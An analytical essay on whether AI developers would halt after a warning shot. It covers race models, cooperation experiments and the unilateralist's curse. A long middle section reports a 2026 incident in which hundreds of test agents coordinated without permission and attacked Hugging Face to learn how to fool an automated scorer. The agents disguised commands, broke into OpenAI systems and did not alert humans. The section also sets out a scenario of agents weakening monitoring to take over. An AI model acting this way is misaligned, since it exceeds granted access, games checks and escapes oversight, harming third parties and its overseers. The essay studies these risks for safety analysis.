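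Any one developer might be able to create nearly all of the danger alone. A joint halt would then be easier to keep, because no developer would want to be the only one continuing. But a developer that stopped alone would achieve almost nothing while any other carried on.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how fast competing laboratories would advance AI in a more realistic setting. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable as AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts. Faster research improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. As in the example above, the total danger at any given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories, and each laboratory counts only its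 own share.

In Gan's main scenario, two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three laboratories, the share is 50% and the probability is 75%. With four, the share is 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%. If three laboratories all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months rather than 18, and the probability would be about 6%. One laboratory adopting the slower pace alone would achieve much less. When Gan let each additional laboratory bring its own danger, individual laboratories sometimes slowed down, but total risk still rose in every case from one laboratory to five.

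These results come from a scenario and are weak evidence of how large the real risk is. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The scenario is more useful for comparing causes. In it, removing the reward for speed reduces the risk more than making laboratories take full account of the danger they create. If each laboratory counted all of that danger but still competed for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each laboratory still ignored most of the danger, the probability would fall to 12%.

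In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build AI with general, human-like abilities even though they expect to be worse off if they build it. They also find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms spend more of it on speed and less on safety.

### Hostility and information

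*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI and cannot choose to halt. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses how careful to be by setting a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

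A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility ("enmity" in the original). If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk *ε* of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss balance, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, they take full precautions.

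With *μ* = 1 and maximum hostility, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the hostility reduces these figures to zero and 60%, because a team that would be fairly content with a rival's success has little reason to risk disaster to prevent it.

Information about capabilities can increase the danger. For the two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each learns only its own capability or both learn everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team takes only the precautions that still leave it ahead of the second strongest, so a close contest is dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take fewer precautions.

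There are exceptions. If hostility is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *μ* = 5 and hostility of one half, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

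These results are about knowing how strong the competitors are, so they give no reason to hide evidence that the technology is dangerous. But a published account of an incident might show both that a system went wrong and that its developer was further ahead than anyone had realised.

Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that a 2024 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues examines how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Fudenberg and Koh's own model is more favourable to openness, because two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms can, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research.

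If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race at top speed. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can slow to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome can last. The boundaries depend on how much a firm's profits grow with its own progress (*α*), how much they shrink with its rival's (*β*), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed (*v*). Keeping pace with safety research becomes possible when the effective rate of disaster reaches (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), and racing remains stable up to (1 − *v*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *v* = ½, both outcomes are possible when the rate is between 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries.

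In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by being ready to race in response. This suggests that when rivals can react quickly, the temptation to break a halt is weaker than in the two-actor model. At risks of 5% and 8%, continuing alone was worth 10 before subtracting the danger. If the other actor would notice and restart soon enough to reduce that to 4, the gain would be less than the expected loss of 5, and a joint halt would hold.

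But pacing works only if rivals notice when one of them moves ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that could develop systems internally for some time before releasing them could build a larger lead before its competitor responded. In part of the middle range, pacing then survived only if the delay before release was short enough.

In their other model, *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and trust matters more. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster eventually becomes certain. The same can happen when each suspects that the other might be a firm that won't stop under any circumstances. If that suspicion is strong, they always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or never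 stop, and if it is slight, two rational firms will very probably stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first.

These models assume that the firms know how the risk grows as they advance. After an incident, the actors would probably have to guess.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on how people behave in these situations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game in which each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move earned more and advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the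 group.

Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their separately measured general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. They were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers planned the comparison of risk levels in advance but looked for the effects of opponents and race position only afterwards, so these effects are less certain. An unsafe player endangered only their own winnings. It is a little worrying that even a higher risk to themselves had so little effect on players, since in a shared catastrophe others would suffer part of the harm.

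In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had 400 students in Germany play a game about a shared danger. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost about €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and announced how much they would give, but they could break these promises.

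When everybody knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the exact loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computer picked it at random after the players had contributed. None of those 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen had contributed too little to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

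A player's share of a known 150-chip target was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others contributed their shares, paying that €6 saved the player from losing €15. When the threshold was uncertain, each extra chip above 100 reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Each player also received €0.05 for every chip contributed, so a chip that cost €1 returned €0.20 to the player who bought it and €2 to the group of ten. The group would have gained if everyone had contributed, but each player did better by keeping the euro. Barrett and Dannenberg say this turns a coordination game, in which players want to contribute if the others do, into a prisoner's dilemma.

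Players were also less likely to keep their promises when the threshold was uncertain. Around four in five gave less than they had promised, although on average they had proposed higher group targets than players who knew the threshold. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had promised, and each group that failed did so because one player gave far less than promised.

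*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) later tested how much uncertainty it takes to cause this change. In the experiment, 500 students again played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five ranges centred on 150 chips. The theory predicted that groups could cooperate only if the range was narrower than about 16 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip.

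| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they promised |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. When it was 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss. Better knowledge of the danger therefore made a large difference only once the range was narrow enough.

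Students playing once for a few euros are a poor model for companies or governments, which can inspect and penalise each other. The players were also equal, and each had to pay to prevent a loss, whereas an AI developer would have to give up something it was already doing. The arithmetic of the experiment applies more easily to AI. An incident may show that a catastrophe is possible without showing how much more capable a system would have to be to cause one. A developer could then reasonably think that its next model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even while believing that somebody's model eventually would.

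Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of these experiments, reports that groups cooperate more when they face a threshold of unknown position than when they face no threshold. In the 2012 experiment, groups with an uncertain threshold contributed nearly 80 chips on average, about half of what they would have needed to reach 150, although purely self-interested players were predicted to contribute none.

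## Why actors who see the same incident disagree about what it shows

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened some of its users in 2023. In a comment on Sydney, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot does no serious harm, so one person can decide that disaster came close while another takes the harmless outcome as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Sydney could not carry out its threats, and many people found them funny. Gwern expected other early warnings to also look like amateurish bugs that a company could easily patch.

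In the previous section's models, an incident raises both actors' estimates of the risk to the same figure. Real actors may reach very different estimates from the same incident. They can disagree about what happened. If they agree on that, they can still disagree about the cause, which might be the AI system's objectives, poor containment or the design of a test. If they also agree on the cause, they can disagree about what it implies for stronger systems. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to all three disputes, even though outside investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning.

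### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a particular weakness and tells it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden text. Each agent is a separate copy of a model that runs commands and writes out its reasoning as it works. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It did not give them direct internet access, and it meant each agent to work alone.

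*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that on 8 July an agent that could not solve its task left a request for help in a software service that other agents also used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were apparently copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

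People at first misunderstood why the agents attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct hidden text days earlier. They held it back because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject text obtained in the wrong way. Most of them apparently attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

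Many agents also helped the group to their own detriment. Some risked failing their tasks to run experiments that could help only the others, and some of these ended their own runs early. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond the task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one wrote. "We should continue." A few declined to take part. None tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. The disguised commands were small tests of ways to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

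The damage was modest for such a large attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data the agents compromised was in five datasets of test solutions. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose models were responsible. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

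Some people doubt even this outline. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a reader who dismissed the whole affair as a marketing pitch. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face discovering the attack and going to the authorities before OpenAI had said anything. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, accepts that the agents reached Hugging Face but writes that they were coordinating "as they were instructed to do". The investigators found that OpenAI had intended to isolate them. However, OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some other settings, and it believes the unauthorised messaging came from that training.

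Higgins is more convincing when he advises caution about the investigation itself. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could remove confidential details, and excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of that model had joined the attack. The investigators caught several errors in this analysis and could not rule out deception. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend on how an AI model classified an enormous amount of reasoning.

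### What caused it

OpenAI's own explanation of the incident includes the models' objectives, the containment and the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around their tasks for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks and readily adopted one another's goals.

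Containment also failed. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the test environment, and OpenAI was not running the monitoring it used elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. One team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agent's use of the board was.

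The agents had a reason to look for solutions that didn't use the permitted weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved with it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the attack, so people can agree on the list and still disagree about which cause matters most. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. He argued that the test requires these systems to break into servers, and that language models often produce odd plans, so developers have to restrict them. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" while hurrying to catch up with Anthropic.

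Other technical critics also fault the containment. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants. She pointed out that a test environment connected to a software-download service was never truly sealed off. In Scientific American, the researcher Saxe suggested that OpenAI should have cut the test off from the outside world completely, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of its setup. Some of the four outside accounts also had hardly any protection. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, a Georgetown University researcher compares them to a front door left open.

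Newport wrote in July, before anyone had published the agents' reasoning in detail, and later evidence has weakened one part of his argument. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one weakness in one program, and many agents recognised that they were not allowed to attack Hugging Face. His charge of carelessness is much better supported, since OpenAI now admits much of it. But poor security explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they attacked it.

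In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the mitigating factors, including missing safeguards and a possibly botched test environment. He accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but replies that people always expected misalignment to work this way. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the world to do so.

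By Carlsmith's definition, the attack looks like misaligned power-seeking. To get a passing score, the agents competently gained access that nobody meant them to have. It is less clear how much of the fault lies in the model itself. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An optimist can infer that the behaviour depends on the setting and that ordinary precautions nearly remove it, while a pessimist can infer that the precautions only hold back a tendency the model still has.

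According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the root causes. The August investigation did not cover those questions, so the public has only OpenAI's own analysis of them.

Some critics think that calling an AI "rogue" excuses the people responsible for it. Higgins quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worries that people build and deploy these systems and then blame "a system from nowhere". The concern is reasonable, but OpenAI chose how to train the model as well as how to contain it, so one can hold the company responsible and still think the model was misaligned.

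### What it means for stronger systems

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He accepts that they hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argues that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, because Anthropic and other companies have had similar, though less severe, incidents.

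Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months before the July attack, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited its own tests or opened a file of answers. She thinks the attack is "more than 50% of the way" from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about another six months, agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work to AI.

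Both forecasts depend on misalignment persisting as capability grows. Amodei holds misalignment roughly constant, and Cotra imagines another jump like the last one. If OpenAI's new training and monitoring are effective, a stronger system could be less likely to mount such an attack. Cotra's 50% is also an impression of how much had changed in half a year, and she gives no scale for checking it.

Newport thinks that people in cybersecurity have reason to worry but that everyone else has little to fear. Higgins thinks the panic did the damage, and argues that journalists and researchers who repeat the industry's stories about powerful agents help the industry shape how the public and policymakers treat AI. An expert in Live Science's *No, OpenAI’s model didn’t go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* similarly recommends separating the technical evidence from the marketing. That is sensible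 advice, and some commentators did exaggerate. One blog post, for example, described the agents as starting several "civilizations". But knowing whom to trust gives little guidance on what stronger agents would do under the same conditions.

People who take the incident seriously can still draw opposite conclusions about policy. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", mainly about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards, which is a reason to build better safeguards. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model. The company's head, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. That conclusion suits a company that hosts open models, but the filters did hinder its analysis. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) describes the incident as exposing deep flaws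 in companies' security and in regulation. None of these readings requires a joint halt, and acting on Delangue's could make one harder by putting capable models in more hands.

### How the same evidence can widen a disagreement

Reasonable people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose they are trying to decide whether the July attack came from a deep alignment fault or from poor containment and a badly designed test. A deep alignment fault would mean that current training methods produce misaligned power-seeking and will produce it in stronger systems too.

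Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives the fault a 5% probability puts its odds at 1 to 19. If the attack was four times as likely with the fault as without it, those odds should be multiplied by four, which makes them 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. Someone who starts at 40% has odds of 2 to 3, which become 8 to 3, or 73%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 35 percentage points to about 55.

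The dispute about causes also affects how much anyone should learn from the incident, because observers may not agree on the factor of four. One observer might think that an attack like this had a 60% chance of happening if the fault exists and a 15% chance if it doesn't, which gives a factor of four. Another might accept the 60% but think that agents with impossible tasks, no safeguards and a leaky test environment had a 40% chance of doing this even without the fault. The factor is then only 1.5, and an observer who starts at 5% ends at 7%.

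Actors also differ in how certain they need to be before they halt. Suppose a halt would save an actor from an expected loss of 100 if the fault exists. If the actor would lose 10 by halting, the halt is worthwhile when the probability of the fault is above 10%, but if it would lose 50, the probability has to be above 50%.

| Belief before | Times likelier with the fault | Belief after | Halts if the threshold is 10%? | Halts if the threshold is 50%? |
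|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 17% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 4 | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7% | No | No |

Each actor stops only if its estimate of the danger passes its own threshold, so actors whose estimates differ only in degree can make opposite choices. The more worried actor will not always be the one that stops. A company that put the danger at 17% and had a threshold of 10% would halt, while a rival that put it at 73% but had a threshold of 80%, perhaps because it had more revenue to lose, would continue.

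More incidents could eventually bring the observers together. After three independent incidents, each four times likelier with the fault, the observer who began at 5% would reach 77%. If each were only 1.5 times likelier, it would take eight to pass 50%. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports other incidents: Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, Meta disclosed one such case, and OpenAI acknowledged a further attack on a German wiki. Incidents at several companies make it harder to blame everything on OpenAI. But they are not fully independent evidence, because careless testing might be common across the industry.

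The incident may hardly change the minds of people who expected it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident looked from outside like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Someone who had already taken those incidents into account would have less to learn in July than a member of the public.

In a forecasting study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to about 1% if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would not be ignoring the evidence, since their estimate would rise tenfold, but it would still be far below the 10% threshold in the example.

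### Why later warnings may be no clearer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that warnings are unlikely to be clear, partly because early misbehaviour tends to look contrived. AI systems have tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only some of the time and in artificial situations, so observers can say that they were playing a role. They add that more alarming behaviour might not appear while systems are still weak enough to be safe, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The July attack began in an artificial hacking test, which makes it easier to dismiss, but the agents broke into a real company.

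They also expect developers to play down worrying evidence, even in their own minds, so that experts never agree on what a single observation means. OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it called the attack "unprecedented" and then a warning shot, though Alexander notes that it may have confessed because law enforcement was already investigating. When a developer does raise the alarm, critics such as Higgins can suspect it of advertising how powerful its models are. People who distrust AI companies therefore have a reason to discount both reassurance and alarm from a developer, which makes evidence that only the developer holds less persuasive.

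People may also get used to repeated incidents, although by the rule above these should usually increase concern. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if AI systems try a little harder to escape each time, each attempt will seem like old news. Futrelle had not gotten used to the incidents by September. He compared the new disclosures to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. But his article appeared less than two months after OpenAI's announcement, and people may take longer than that to lose interest.

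Finally, an AI system too weak to kill everyone may cause a disaster that people blame on something other than misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. In both cases, they would be presenting more capable AI as the remedy. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face was partly similar. The company promised stronger protections, but it also encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models so that they could find weaknesses before attackers did.

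### Would a flagrant escape attempt persuade people?

People often reply that some evidence would be too clear to explain away. Suppose a company had complete records of a model copying its own trained parameters to an outside server and disabling the security systems that might stop it. This would show that the model was both capable and misaligned, and an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

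The July attack only partly tests this reply. The records are extensive, and the agents broke out of their test environment, but they did so to pass a test. The investigators did not report any attempt to survive or avoid shutdown. Alexander cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, from a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. Sceptics who were waiting for a rogue AI have therefore not yet seen one.

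Even so, the attack seems to have influenced some people. Cotra was wrong about the scale of the attack and the agents' aims before she saw the records, and seeing them left her much more worried. In 2023 Amodei thought that slowing AI development made little sense, but by September 2026 he was calling for it. He gave two reasons: the attack, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI held back some of its training. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI made the attack the subject of its first thematic brief. According to *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026), the attack showed that agents can form dangerous goals of their own even during a seemingly benign task. Sceptics could fairly object to the word "benign", since the task was to attack software.

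Many of those who found the attack alarming were already worried about AI. One was the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who in *Going rogue* called it the clearest warning shot so far. Higgins had access to the investigators' findings and was still unconvinced three months later. Newport's essay came too early to show how the full evidence would have affected him. The reactions of a few writers don't show how opinion changed among the people who decide what to build, but they resemble the Bayesian example, in which the views of the person who was already fairly worried changed the most.

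Cotra is not sure there will be another warning as clear as the July incident before it is too late. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, because they were reasoning about an automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have hidden, and that later agents might cover their tracks better. She also worries that companies could hide such incidents.

### When everyone is convinced but nobody knows it

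Even if the evidence persuades every developer, they may still carry on, because each also needs to know that the others are persuaded. In the previous section's assurance game, with risks of 12% and 13%, an actor had to be 87% sure that its rival would halt before it would halt too.

Two companies might each privately reach those estimates and be 95% sure that the other has too. But suppose the first company suspects that the second is only 80% sure that the first has reached them. It will then expect the second to continue, because 80% is less than the 87% it would need to halt, and so the first will continue as well. If the second company reasons the same way, neither stops, even though both see the danger and are nearly certain that the other sees it.

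The actors lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two engineers at rival companies might learn each other's views in a private conversation, but their employers would still be guessing. A public announcement works better because everyone hears it and can see that the others have heard it.

Much of the evidence about escaping agents was private before the summer of 2026. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth knew that models had broken out of test environments before, but a competitor might not have known. According to Booth, the law did not require OpenAI to disclose even the July attack, because the relevant rules in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. If a developer keeps a smaller incident private,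 its rivals don't learn that it has a new reason to worry.

The published investigations have made the main facts about the 700 agents common knowledge among developers. But a developer cannot assume that the others have drawn the same conclusion, because they have also seen Newport's explanation and others like it. Public statements by OpenAI and Amodei are some evidence of what they concluded, though a company may sound worried to please regulators or to encourage its competitors to slow down.

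A costly delay is better evidence of what a company believes. Amodei also proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators could then report whether a company that says it is alarmed acts like it. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to this and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers.

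## How one holdout can undo a general halt

Suppose four of the five leading developers stop after an incident and the fifth, the holdout, carries on. This is unilateral continuation. The four have given up revenue and progress, but the danger from the holdout remains. If the holdout starts to overtake them, they may decide that stopping was a mistake and restart.

### Why an actor might hold out

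A developer might hold out because it thinks its system is safe. For example, it might blame the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's poor containment and believe that its own containment is better. Another might agree with its rivals about the danger but be willing to accept more risk. A third might want everyone to stop but expect some rivals to keep training in secret.

These developers need different remedies. One that thinks its system is safe needs evidence, ideally from its own models, where outside evaluators could try to reproduce the fault. Evidence would do little to stop a developer that already believes in the danger and accepts it, but legal liability could give it more to lose by continuing, and compensation could give it less to lose by stopping. One that fears its rivals will cheat needs some way to check what they are doing, but such checks wouldn't persuade a company that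 sees no danger. A heavy enough penalty could stop all of them, if somebody had the authority to impose it.

Outsiders may struggle to tell why a company is holding out. A company that accepts more risk than its rivals do may prefer to say it fears they would cheat, since this shifts the blame to them. The rivals could test this claim by offering to let the company inspect them. If it agrees that the inspections would catch cheating and still won't stop, it must have another reason.

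### The most optimistic estimate decides

An actor can also hold out with good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which everyone wants what is best for all, but any member can act alone. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone.

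In one real example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each actor estimates the value of going ahead, and its estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake when its error makes the estimate positive. If each actor has a probability *p* of making this mistake and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 10%, this is 41% for five actors and 88% for twenty. To keep the probability for twenty actors below 10%, *p* would have to be about 0.5%.

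A general halt can fail even if no actor is an optimist by nature. When anyone can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on whoever has the highest estimate of the value of continuing. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, even though its average tends to get closer. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of five estimates is too high by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of twenty by about 1.9.

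AI developers have motives besides the common good, which makes matters worse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that a self-interested actor can go wrong by overestimating its own gain, or by being right about that gain while everyone else loses.

A halt also has to last. If five developers reconsidered every year, each with a 10% chance of restarting, the chance that at least one would restart within three years would be 79%. This estimate is probably too high, because a company that held firm last year is more likely to hold firm this year. But even a small yearly chance of restarting matters if the halt has to last many years.

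The same problem arises when an agreement needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a halt began only once every developer had signed, the developer least in favor of it could block it. If it could begin once most had signed, no single developer could veto it, but any that hadn't signed could carry on.

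### When actors judge alike

The figures of 41% and 88% assume that each actor decides independently. Real developers see much of the same evidence and use similar methods, so their judgements are likely to be correlated. At the extreme, they would all reach the same conclusion, and adding more developers would make no difference. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 50% chance that they all follow one shared analysis, and that otherwise they judge independently.

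| Number of actors | Chance of at least one continuing: independent judgements | Intermediate case | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Correlated judgments make a lone holdout less likely, but they also make it more likely that nobody stops. If each of five actors has a one-in-ten chance of continuing, the chance that all five continue is one in 100,000 when they judge independently and one in ten when they judge identically. Having nobody stop is worse than having one holdout if every system adds to the danger, and it leaves no cautious majority to put pressure on the others.

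An incident can make developers more or less willing to stop. Publishing the full records should bring their judgements of the risk closer together, though whether they then stop depends on what the records contain. If each company investigates its own incidents and keeps the results private, their judgements are more likely to diverge, and one company may be much more confident than the rest that it can safely continue.

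### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They could begin by sharing their information and reasoning, although people often still disagree afterward.

They could also adjust their estimates. At an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than their estimate. Similarly, a developer could ask how likely it is to be right if it is the only one that thinks going ahead is safe. In one example with four actors, the best rule is to go ahead only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, this rule cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead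 from about 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse should not be treated as a flaw that affects all agents.

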